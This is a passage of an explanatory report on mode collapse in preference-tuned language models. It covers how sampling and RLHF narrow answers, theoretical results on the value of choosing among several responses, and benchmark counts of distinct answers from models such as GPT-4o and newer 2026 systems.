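# Near-duplicate answers from aligned language models and the user's choice among several responses

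## How a language model produces several answers to one request

A language model can answer the same request many times, and the user can keep the answer that suits them best. Chat products support this with a retry button, and sometimes by showing two answers side by side. The benefit to the user depends on how much the answers differ. Developers tune nearly all the chatbots people use towards responses that raters prefer, and models tuned this way often give nearly identical answers.

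Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023 in *NoveltyBench*, a test of whether models can give varied answers. All five printed responses recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, with small differences in wording, such as "excellent choice" and "excellent all-around choice". The eight authors also answered the question themselves and named eight different cars: a Subaru BRZ, a Honda Civic, a Toyota Camry, a Prius, a Mazda CX-5, a Tesla Model Y, a Volvo XC90 and a 2025 Rivian R1S, although the question was about 2023. They all worked or studied at one university, so a more mixed group's answers would probably have varied more.

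GPT-4o is now an old model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that ChatGPT was running on GPT-6 models by October 2026, so the car example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is now. Repetition isn't always a fault, either. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a person who hears the same question repeatedly will probably give the same answer, and people want consistency in medicine or law. But repetition doesn't help someone who asks for a second recommendation, because they have already read the first.

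### Drawing a response from a distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

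$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

For any given prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could produce, and each response is a draw from that distribution. If the model has a 90 per cent chance of recommending the RAV4, five responses will all recommend it about 59 per cent of the time. Five matching responses suggest that the model favours that car, but they don't establish how strongly, because a model that recommended it only 55 per cent of the time would still do so five times in a row about once in twenty attempts.

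Two settings change how the draw works. The first, temperature, divides the model's raw score $z_i$ for each token by a number $T$ before the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

At a temperature of $T = 1$, the probabilities stay as the model computes them. If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75 and 25, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 99 and 1. The other setting, top-p (or nucleus sampling), keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. With top-p at 0.9, a token with a probability of 92 per cent is the only one kept.

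Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. They describe this as the best case for diversity, since most services default to a lower temperature or to top-p. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution further, but it does so for every token, so misspelt words and broken sentences become more likely along with different answers.

Developers can no longer count on being able to set temperature and top-p. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both settings, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for that model. Kimi K2.5, part of a Chinese model family, fixes both settings and returns one response per request, while older Kimi versions allowed up to five. With such models, more variety has to come from the prompt or the model's training.

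### Where the distribution comes from

Training runs in stages, and each stage reshapes the probabilities.

In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text in any plausible way, so it might follow a question about cars with an answer, a forum argument or a list of further questions.

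Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now it predicts the tokens of a helpful answer. After this stage it usually answers a question instead of extending it.

The developer then trains a separate model, called a reward model, on raters' preferences. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. After training on these comparisons, the reward model gives any response to a prompt a single score, which is higher if raters would be more likely to approve of the response.

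Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses that number as a target. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. To stop the model from drifting too far in pursuit of the score, developers subtract a penalty. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, write the full reward as

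$$R(x, y) = RM(x, y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)\, \|\, \pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $RM$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{RL}$ is the model in training and $\pi_{SFT}$ is the supervised model it started from. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second and equals zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$, which Kirk and colleagues set at 0.05, is the price of moving.

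Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. For each pair of preferred and rejected responses, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A coefficient again controls how far the model can move from that copy.

Preference tuning includes RLHF, DPO and related methods, whether the raters are people or other models. In this report, an aligned model is one that has been through both instruction tuning and preference tuning. Raters in the standard procedure judge individual responses, never a whole set, which is relevant to the dispute over what causes the narrowing.

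### Drawing again and asking for another

A candidate set is the set of responses a user can choose from. A user can assemble one in several ways, which look similar on the screen but differ in what the model's context contains when it generates each response.

When a user presses a regenerate button, the model "performs a new sampling process" with the same prompt and preceding conversation, according to Cloudscape's *Response regeneration*, a guide for interface designers. The rejected answer doesn't affect the new one, so the two responses are independent samples with joint probability $p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(y_2 \mid x)$. A model that is very likely to choose the RAV4 the first time is just as likely to choose it the second time.

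Side-by-side responses are usually independent samples too. Google occasionally shows users of its AI Studio two responses to one prompt and asks which they prefer, mainly to learn what people find helpful. ChatGPT has done the same, and in *Stupid Feature*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the two options were practically identical except that the first word of one was capitalized. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a product can ask users to choose between responses with no meaningful difference. Some tools let users set up the comparison themselves. Dartmouth's *How can I compare the results of two different models?* explains how to send one prompt to several models or to several instances of the same model.

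In joint generation, the model produces each response with the earlier ones in its context. This happens when a user asks for five cars in one reply, because the model has already written the first car when it produces the second. It also happens when the user reads an answer and types "give me a different one", because the earlier answer stays in the conversation. The second response $y_2$ depends on the first, $y_1$, so the probability of the pair given the request $x$ is $p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$. When the user asks for something different, the model has a specific earlier answer to differ from.

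Regenerate buttons can also change the request. In Dartmouth's chat tool, the regenerate icon offers "Add Details" and "More Concise" next to "Try Again", according to Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*. The first two options ask for much the same content at another length.

Choosing also requires that earlier answers remain available, and ChatGPT users have complained that they do not. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, ZhurinovBeket wrote about how they used to generate several versions of a response and pick among them, then found that each new version erased the last. Someone in the thread suggested typing "regenerate" as a new message. This keeps the old answer visible, but it also turns independent sampling into joint generation, because the old answer is now in the model's context. The behaviour has varied since. In *Urgent regression*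 (2026), a user reported in August that the arrows for switching between versions came back after regenerating but could vanish again when the page reloaded. In *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, another subscriber explained that earlier versions matter for long documents because the first attempt is often partly useful and a writer may want to merge good sections from different attempts.

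### Near-duplicates and mode collapse

A near-duplicate is a response that gives someone who has read another response in the set almost nothing new, even if the wording differs. The five RAV4 answers are near-duplicates. So are two stories with the same plot but different character names, an example Zhang and colleagues use to explain their own test of sameness. Other cases depend on the reader. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, its five responses were "Silver Mist", "Silvermist" twice, "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". Someone naming an actual horse might care about the difference between Silver and Luna, but the five names look like one idea compared with the researchers' own suggestions, which included Jumpy, Oolong and Greg.

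Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's probability on one or a few responses when many would be acceptable. The term comes from research on generative adversarial networks, image generators trained to produce pictures that a second network mistakes for real ones. These generators sometimes produce only a handful of convincing pictures. In a language model, users see mode collapse as near-duplicates among independent samples. A list can hide the collapse, since a model may name five cars in one reply and still recommend the RAV4 every time someone asks for just one.

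### Early observations, 2022 and 2023

The early evidence comes from models that have long since been replaced, and it matters now mostly as the source of the vocabulary and of the argument about causes. The term "mode collapse" caught on for language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous researcher then at the company Conjecture. The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, a base model from the same family. Asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model kept giving the same stock reply that there is no one answer, often with more than 99 per cent probability on individual tokens. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9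 the text soon became incoherent.

A commenter later reran the question about bugs and found that only about 36 per cent of responses opened with the evasive template, while roughly half said plainly that bugs are real. The post's title had originally blamed RLHF, but janus then learned that text-davinci-002 had probably never gone through RLHF. A follow-up post from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It also reports that the collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models that had gone through RLHF.

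OpenAI had compared several "KL budgets", or limits on how far tuning may move a model from its starting point, for a question-answering system called WebGPT. Evaluators had judged the factual quality of single answers. In another comment under the original post, a commenter suggested showing evaluators three samples from each model instead, on a task such as generating story ideas. The evaluators would then probably favour a much lower budget, and OpenAI could serve a more varied model for such tasks. Nobody in the thread ran the experiment.

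Kirk and colleagues made the first careful measurements a year later. They trained versions of LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, then drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, as measured by their word sequences and by embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of meaning. There was no meaningful difference on a third measure, which counts contradictions and entailments between sentences. They also found no meaningful difference in initial experiments on instruction following, which is closer to what chat users do, but they suspected that their measures suited only short texts. Finally, they tested whether diversity could be restored by a heavier KL penalty, which should hold the model closer to its more varied starting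 point. The heavier penalty reduced the quality of the summaries, as expected, but it also reduced their diversity.

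## What several answers are worth to the person choosing: the theory

### When a set of answers gives a real choice

Someone who can choose among several answers may end up with a better one than if they had received only one. Philosophers call this the instrumental value of choice, meaning the value options have because of what they lead to. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that choice has no value for its own sake, but he treats its instrumental value as fairly uncontroversial. Instrumental value is the kind that matters when a user asks a model for several answers.

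Gustafsson's argument depends on conditions under which a larger set of options would be worth more than a smaller one, and some of them also apply to candidate sets. An extra option counts when a reasonable person could prefer either it or the existing option, as with buying insurance or keeping the money, but adds nothing when every reasonable person would prefer the existing one. In an example Gustafsson takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a buyer who can choose only one car is offered a second that is much like it but has a defective gearbox. The buyer now has two cars to choose from but no better prospects than before. A set with one option gives no choice, however good the option is, and five recommendations of the same RAV4 are close to such a set.

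A candidate set therefore gives a real choice when more than one response is acceptable, the acceptable responses differ in a way the user cares about, and the user can tell them apart well enough to pick. The last condition goes beyond Gustafsson's, which apply whether or not people recognise which preferences are reasonable.

Several responses to an arithmetic question usually give the user no useful choice of answer. The only acceptable answer to 17 times 24 is 408, so another response either repeats that number or gets it wrong. A pupil might still want several explanations, because one may be much easier to follow than another. One could add 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, while another could subtract 17 from 17 × 25. But a pupil who receives 408 and 418 and can't check either has no good way to choose between them, although the disagreement does show that at least one is wrong.

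A condolence note has no single right version. One note might recall a moment with the person who died, while another might offer practical help or refer to the family's faith. The user knows the family and the model doesn't, so the user can often tell which note would be welcome. Three notes that all express sorrow in general terms help the user little more than one would, even if they don't share a sentence. Someone writing in a second language may struggle to tell a warm note from a stiff one, in which case even very different notes don't give them much of a choice.

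Thousands of baby names are acceptable in principle, and parents can judge each one in a second, but any one couple will reject most of them. Sofia and Sophia are near-duplicates for many parents, but a family with Italian relatives may care a lot about the spelling. Ten popular names may look varied to most readers but be useless to parents who want an unusual one.

### Where sameness is right and where it is a loss

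*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2026) sorts requests into eight categories by what would make two responses meaningfully different.

| Kind of request | Example | Difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
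| Random generation | Roll an imaginary six-sided die | A different outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | A different strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Different creative elements, such as genre or tone |
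| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | A different view |

To check the categories against people's own judgement, Jain and colleagues had two groups of 11 annotators mark 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or different. One group saw the definition for the relevant category, and the other was told only to consider whether a user would find the responses meaningfully different. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the categories capture most of the differences people notice without the definitions. People agreed least about creative writing, where 74 per cent of individual judgements matched, compared with 99 per cent for questions with one correct answer. The researchers left out mathematical problems because their annotators weren't proficient enough to judge them, and neither are many users who ask for alternative solutions.

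Variety does harm when a question has only one right answer. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or asked models in general terms for different answers, five responses to such a question contained about two distinct answers. At least one of the two must be wrong, and a user who needed to ask may not know which.

Many requests need consistency in one part of the response and variety in another. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, classifies the purposes a response serves. Factual accuracy and safety favour consistent responses, while usefulness to the user and fair representation of different groups usually favour varied ones. The request "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" involves several of these purposes. Every response should agree about drug interactions and dangerous doses, but the responses should offer more than one approach to treatment. Disagreement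 about the maximum dose would endanger the patient, but if every response recommends the same drug, the patient may never hear about physiotherapy. A single score for how varied the responses are doesn't show whether they differ on doses or on treatments.

Dhingra also distinguishes variety across responses from variety within one response, and reports that current models lean towards variety within one response. This may be enough for the patient, because one good response can describe several treatments. But the person writing to a bereaved family needs a finished note, and a single note that combines a memory, a reference to faith and an offer of help is not a substitute for three separate notes to choose from. Candidate sets are most useful for requests like this, where the user will choose one complete response and use it.

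### The chance of finding a rare kind of answer

Suppose that 4 per cent of a model's condolence notes offer practical help, and a user would want such a note if they saw one. A set of independent samples fails this user only if every sample lacks the offer. If each response has probability $p$ of being the wanted kind, the chance that a set of $k$ contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.04$ and $k = 4$, this comes to 15 per cent. Ten samples raise it to 34 per cent, and the user needs 17 for an even chance.

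Joint generation could help by avoiding repeats, but it can't do much when the wanted kind of note is rare. If each of four responses still has a 4 per cent chance of being that kind, the chance that the set contains one can't exceed 16 per cent, however the model varies them. To raise that limit, the model has to become more likely to write that kind of note. Avoiding repeats matters much more for common kinds. If there are four kinds of note and each has a 25 per cent chance, four independent samples include the wanted one 68 per cent of the time, while a set with one note of each kind always does.

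Coverage is the share of prompts for which the set contains a response of the given kind, and the formula gives coverage only if $p$ is the same for every prompt. An average of 4 per cent could also come from a model that always gives the wanted kind on one prompt in 25 and never gives it on the rest. Coverage would then stay at 4 per cent however many samples were drawn. Mode collapse pushes a model towards this extreme, because each prompt keeps producing its own most likely response. An average rate therefore isn't enough to predict coverage, and researchers interested in whether sets include particular values have measured coverage directly.

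### Why similar options add little

Often an answer suits a user more or less well, and a choice helps by letting them take the best. A simple calculation illustrates how much similarity reduces that benefit. Let the worth of each option to the user follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let every pair of options have the same correlation $r$. A high correlation means that a user who likes one option more than expected will probably like the others more too. The worth of option $i$ is then

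$$X_i = \sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\,E_i$$

where $Z$ is the part that all the options share and $E_i$ is the part that belongs to option $i$ alone, all of them independent standard normals. This decomposition is standard in statistics and appears, for example, in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026).

The user gets the same $Z$ whichever option they pick, and $Z$ averages zero. They can gain only from the $E_i$, so the expected value of the best option is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times what it would be if the options were independent.

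| Options | Independent ($r=0$) | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |

A single option has an expected worth of 0, so each entry is the gain from having a choice, in standard deviations. Ten options with a correlation of 0.9 add 0.49, less than two independent options add. It takes 17 such options to add more than two independent ones, and more than a thousand to add as much as four independent ones.

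These numbers are calculated, not measured from real users. The calculation assumes that the options' worth is normally distributed and equally correlated, and that the user reads everything without effort, identifies the best option without error and has no use for the others. It also assumes that varied options are as good on average as similar ones. The correlation $r$ is between the options' worth to the user, not between their embeddings. Two condolence notes could have nearly identical embeddings even if only one contained a sentence that would upset the family.

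Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. With four options, going from a correlation of 0.9 to independence adds about 0.70 standard deviations, so a user would still benefit from the more varied set if its options were worse on average by less than that. If the user's impression of what distinguishes the options is imperfect and has a correlation of $q$ with their true worth, the gain is $q$ times as large. When $q$ is 0.5, the user gets half the benefit, and a user who can't tell the options apart gets none.

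### A guarantee for a population that disagrees

The developer of a model has to serve many users whose tastes differ. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) work out how well $k$ responses can serve them. They compare two policies, where a policy gives the probability of each response a model might make to a prompt. One policy shows a randomly chosen user $k$ responses, and a rival policy shows the same user one response, which can be anything. The set of $k$ wins if the user finds any of its responses at least as good as the rival's.

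They prove that for every $k$ there is a policy offering $k$ answers that wins with probability at least $k/(k+1)$ on every prompt, whatever the rival offers. The guaranteed probability is 50 per cent with one answer, 80 per cent with four and about 91 per cent with ten.

The proof starts from a symmetry. Suppose the rival draws its response from some distribution, and the other side draws all $k$ of its responses from the same distribution. The rival's response is then one of $k+1$ interchangeable draws, so the user strictly prefers it to all the others with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. Otherwise, the set of $k$ responses wins.

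In this argument, the copying side knows the rival's distribution in advance, but a developer can't. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that this knowledge isn't needed. When one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides may randomise, a player who commits to a strategy first can secure as much as one who first learns the opponent's strategy. So some policy achieves $k/(k+1)$ against every rival.

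Cai and Zheng show that this policy can draw its $k$ responses independently from a single well-chosen distribution, rather than having to choose them together. They imagine a game with $k+1$ players, each of whom picks a distribution over responses and scores when the user strictly prefers their response to everyone else's. The game has an equilibrium in which all the players use the same distribution. Each then scores with probability at most $1/(k+1)$, and no player can do better by switching. So no rival response can beat all $k$ independent draws from the equilibrium distribution with probability greater than $1/(k+1)$.

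No method can guarantee more for every population. If there are very many possible responses and users rank them in random orders, any $k$ responses include one that a user prefers to an outside rival only about $k/(k+1)$ of the time. A policy that meets the guarantee with four answers can't omit a response that more than a fifth of users rank first, because a rival could offer that response and those users would prefer it.

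Cai and Zheng assume that each user either has a fixed ranking of the possible responses or follows a standard choice model called Plackett–Luce, in which the user picks each response with a probability proportional to its score. Either way, a user's opinion of one response can't depend on what else is in the set. They also assume that the user, or a program acting for them, reliably finds the best response, though they acknowledge that people may not want to inspect a large set. They ran no experiments with language models, so their work doesn't show how close practical training could come to the guarantee.

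### Why extra samples can be wasted

Cai and Zheng also prove that the best policy for giving one response can be poor at giving several. Their result concerns Nash learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning that looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy when each gives one response.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and 51 per cent of users prefer A. If a tie counts as half a win, as is usual in comparisons of single responses, the best policy for one answer is always to give A. Whether a user gets four samples from that policy or a hundred, they are all A, so a rival that offers B still wins over the 49 per cent who prefer it. The majority can be arbitrarily close to 50 per cent, so extra samples from such a policy can't guarantee a win rate appreciably above one half.

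Now suppose the policy gives A and B with equal probability. A rival offering B beats four samples only if the user prefers B and all four samples are A, which has a probability of $0.49 \times 1/16$, or about 3 per cent. The four samples win about 97 per cent of the time. Joint generation could do better still, since showing one A and one B would satisfy every user with only two answers.

Cai and Zheng expect RLHF to have the same weakness when most users prefer one response, but their proof doesn't cover RLHF. Its KL penalty keeps some probability on less popular responses, and experiments have to show how much remains in practice.

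A policy designed for choosing among several answers has a weaker guarantee for users who read only one. If a policy meets Cai and Zheng's guarantee for $k$ answers but the user sees only $\ell < k$, the guarantee falls to $\ell/(k+1)$. For a policy built for four answers and sampled once, that is 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a policy built for one. These are worst-case figures, and the loss may be much smaller for a given prompt. But the best distribution depends on how many responses the user will see, and in a chat product with a regenerate button, that number is unknown when the model produces the first response.

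Plackett–Luce gives every copy of a response a fresh random score, so two copies of A beat an equally good B two times out of three. If users have fixed rankings instead, both copies have the same worth to a given user, and together they beat B half the time. The $k/(k+1)$ guarantee holds either way, but fixed rankings better describe how people read near-duplicates. A person who dislikes a condolence note won't usually like it better on seeing it again, so a Plackett–Luce estimate would overstate the value of a candidate set that contains a second copy.

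### A few differently tuned models

A developer could also keep several models and let each user settle on the one that suits them. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, study how small such a portfolio can be. They start from a fixed list of reward functions, which might score responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A user's taste is a set of weights $w$ on those scores, adding up to one. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be the average weighted reward of policy $\pi$, minus any penalty for moving away from the starting model, and let $\mathrm{opt}_w$ be the best achievable value. A portfolio is good enough if, for every possible $w$, it contains some policy with

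$$J_w(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}_w - \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the losses the developer is willing to accept.

A small portfolio can meet this condition because a model tuned for one set of weights is often nearly the best for many others. The algorithm, called PALM, lays out a grid of possible weights and obtains a new policy only where it can't show that an existing one is good enough. It then discards policies that the others make redundant. In a test with three reward functions, PALM obtained policies for 14 of the 61 grid points and kept six. The largest portfolios in the four tests held between three and six policies. Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on portfolio size that doesn't depend on the number of users but grows exponentially with the number of reward functions.

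Models tuned with different reward weights can still give nearly the same answer. In one test, Kim and colleagues used two rewards, one for better responses and one for safer ones, and asked each model in a portfolio of three whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. When they spaced the weights evenly, the middle model gave almost the same response as the model tuned only for safety. When PALM chose the weights, it put about 70 per cent of the middle model's weighting on the reward for better responses, and that model's response differed from both of the others.

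With a portfolio of models, users can choose one model and keep it instead of reading several responses every time. A portfolio also avoids the penalty for people who read only one answer, because each model can be tuned to its own users. But the portfolio's guarantee covers average reward across prompts, while Cai and Zheng's holds for each prompt separately. The portfolio's guarantee also covers only differences that the chosen reward functions measure. Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour won't distinguish parents who want an old family name from parents who want an unusual one, and the same couple may want to see both kinds before deciding, which still requires several different answers to one request.

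## Counting the different answers in repeated samples

Researchers have given a model the same prompt several times and counted the different answers to measure how often a regenerated answer is really new. The count depends on when two answers are treated as the same, which the main studies define differently.

### How NoveltyBench counts

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that allow more than one good answer. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, covering random choices (roll a 20-sided die), facts with many correct answers (list a capital city in Africa), creative writing and opinions. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and include "How can I learn to code?" and a request for a dating profile. GPT-4o selected the WildChat prompts that seemed to allow several valid answers, and its choices agreed with the researchers' labels on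 85 of 100 prompts they checked.

The model under test answers each prompt ten times, with independent sampling at a temperature of 1. The benchmark then groups responses that are functionally equivalent. Two responses are equivalent if a user who has seen one would not benefit from seeing the other. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a small language model to classify pairs as equivalent or not. They also tried standard measures of textual similarity, but these matched their labels less well.

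The first response starts a group. The program compares each later response with one randomly chosen member of every existing group, and the response joins the first group it matches or starts a new one. If $c_i$ is the group of response $i$, the number of distinct answers among $k$ responses is

$$\text{distinct}_k = |\{c_1, \ldots, c_k\}|$$

Five recommendations of the RAV4 should count as one distinct answer. But a nonsensical response can count as distinct too, so the benchmark has a second measure that includes quality:

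$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\, n_2 u_2 + \cdots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + \cdots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of response $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10. The term $n_i$ is 1 if the response starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, so repeats add nothing to the score. The patience $p$ is the probability that a user asks for another response after reading one. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.8, which gives the user an 80 per cent chance of reaching the second response and a 13 per cent chance of reaching the tenth. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the maximum at 10.

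With four responses, the weights add up to $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.952$. If the four are equivalent and each is worth 8, only the first counts, and the utility is $8 / 2.952 = 2.7$. If they are all distinct and each is worth 7, every response counts, and the utility is $7 \times 2.952 / 2.952 = 7.0$. The slightly worse but varied set therefore scores much higher. With ten responses, a perfect answer followed by nine copies scores only 2.2.

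### The scores of 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models, all of which are now old. These are some of their results:

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

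Someone who asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same question ten times would usually have seen one or two different answers. The model's utility score was barely above 2.2, the score for a perfect answer and nine copies of it.

The two smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, gave the most distinct answers. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest count of all 20 models, but many of its answers were poor, so its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the larger models did better when only the first answer counted, but their utility fell faster as the user's assumed patience rose. A user who reads one answer and a user who reads ten could therefore reasonably prefer different models.

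The NoveltyBench website lists each of these counts exactly 1 higher, with GPT-4o at 3.88. The lower figures are probably right. In December 2025, contributors to Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, re-ran the benchmark on GPT-4o mini and counted 2.62 distinct answers, compared with 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the website.

There appear to be no published NoveltyBench scores for the leading models of 2026. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gathers results from several creativity tests but has no NoveltyBench score for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, gave 3.09 distinct answers, close to GPT-4o's count.

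### How far to trust these scores

Zhang and colleagues give the classifier's accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79 per cent in the body of their paper and 71 per cent in an appendix, without explaining the difference. When the classifier is wrong, it either treats a real alternative as a duplicate or counts a reworded copy as new. Since the same classifier scored every model, a large gap like the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B is probably real, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (2.88 and 2.65) may not be.

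The human baseline is also limited. It consists of the eight researchers' own answers to the 100 curated prompts, which together were more varied than most models' answers. The researchers were all at the same university, which probably made their answers less varied, but they also knew the benchmark was about variety, which may have encouraged unusual answers. The 1,000 real prompts have no human baseline.

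Another problem with utility is that no user rates the answers. The quality score $u_i$ comes from a reward model and is rescaled to resemble the scores GPT-4 gave on another test. A response gets the same score whoever is asking, so the score can't reflect the preferences of a couple who dislike popular baby names. The score also depends on the reward model. The Inspect Evals re-run used a smaller one and got a utility of 3.55 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 3.11 in the original paper, even though the distinct counts nearly matched. The patience of 0.8 is also an assumption, and the benchmark doesn't establish how much variety people want.

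### One-word answers from the models of 2026

If answers are short enough, a program can compare them exactly, without a classifier. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times, in separate conversations, with a requested temperature of 1. Most of the answers date from September and early October 2026, so the census includes much newer models than NoveltyBench does.

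The number of different words in a model's eight answers is the relevant figure for someone who keeps asking that one model. Parikh reports it as a share of the answers, which I multiplied by eight to get the approximate averages below.

| Model | Different words in eight answers |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 |
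| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4 |

The lowest possible figure is 1, so the newer models in the table nearly always repeat themselves, more than GPT-4o does. Phi-4's answers vary much more, partly because some are mistakes. In a sample of 22 answers that only Phi-4 gave, 15 were valid. Most of the other seven were outside the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

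Different models also tend to choose the same word. Across all 105 models, "oak" makes up 95 per cent of the trees and "hammer" 95 per cent of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounts for at least 80 per cent of all answers. When Parikh asked the models just to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". The less common answers are also predictable. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91 per cent are mustard. Asking for something unusual increased variety only a little. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain request, but durian and rambutan made up 78 per cent of the answers.

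Parikh scores each model's conformity by its surprisal, the average of $-\log_2$ of the share of other models' answers that match its own, with a small adjustment for answers no other model gave. Each extra bit means that the other models are half as likely to give the same answers. Claude Opus 4.5 is the most conformist at 1.00 bits and Phi-4 the least at 5.30. Parikh could switch off the reasoning step before the answer in 25 models, and 22 of them gave less conventional answers without it. Newer releases from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Qwen tend to be more conformist, but some recent Claude models are less conformist than earlier ones. Comparing models of similar size shows no clear trend across the six major developers.

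People's answers vary more than the models'. In 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with older surveys in which American students listed examples of a category. On average, the most common first answer made up 36 per cent of the students' responses, while the most common model answer made up 69 per cent of the models'. The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14 per cent of the students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. The tasks weren't identical, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and the students were themselves a fairly uniform group.

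The one-word limit doesn't explain the repetition, because "oak" still came first in 95 per cent of the replies about trees when Parikh dropped the limit. But people rarely need a chatbot to name a tree, and a model that always says "oak" might still write two quite different condolence notes, so longer texts need a separate test.

### Two stories from the same prompt

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected 44 story prompts from a Reddit forum, each with two human-written stories of 200 to 300 words. The two stories appeared within 15 minutes of each other, which made it less likely that one writer had borrowed from the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote two stories for each prompt.

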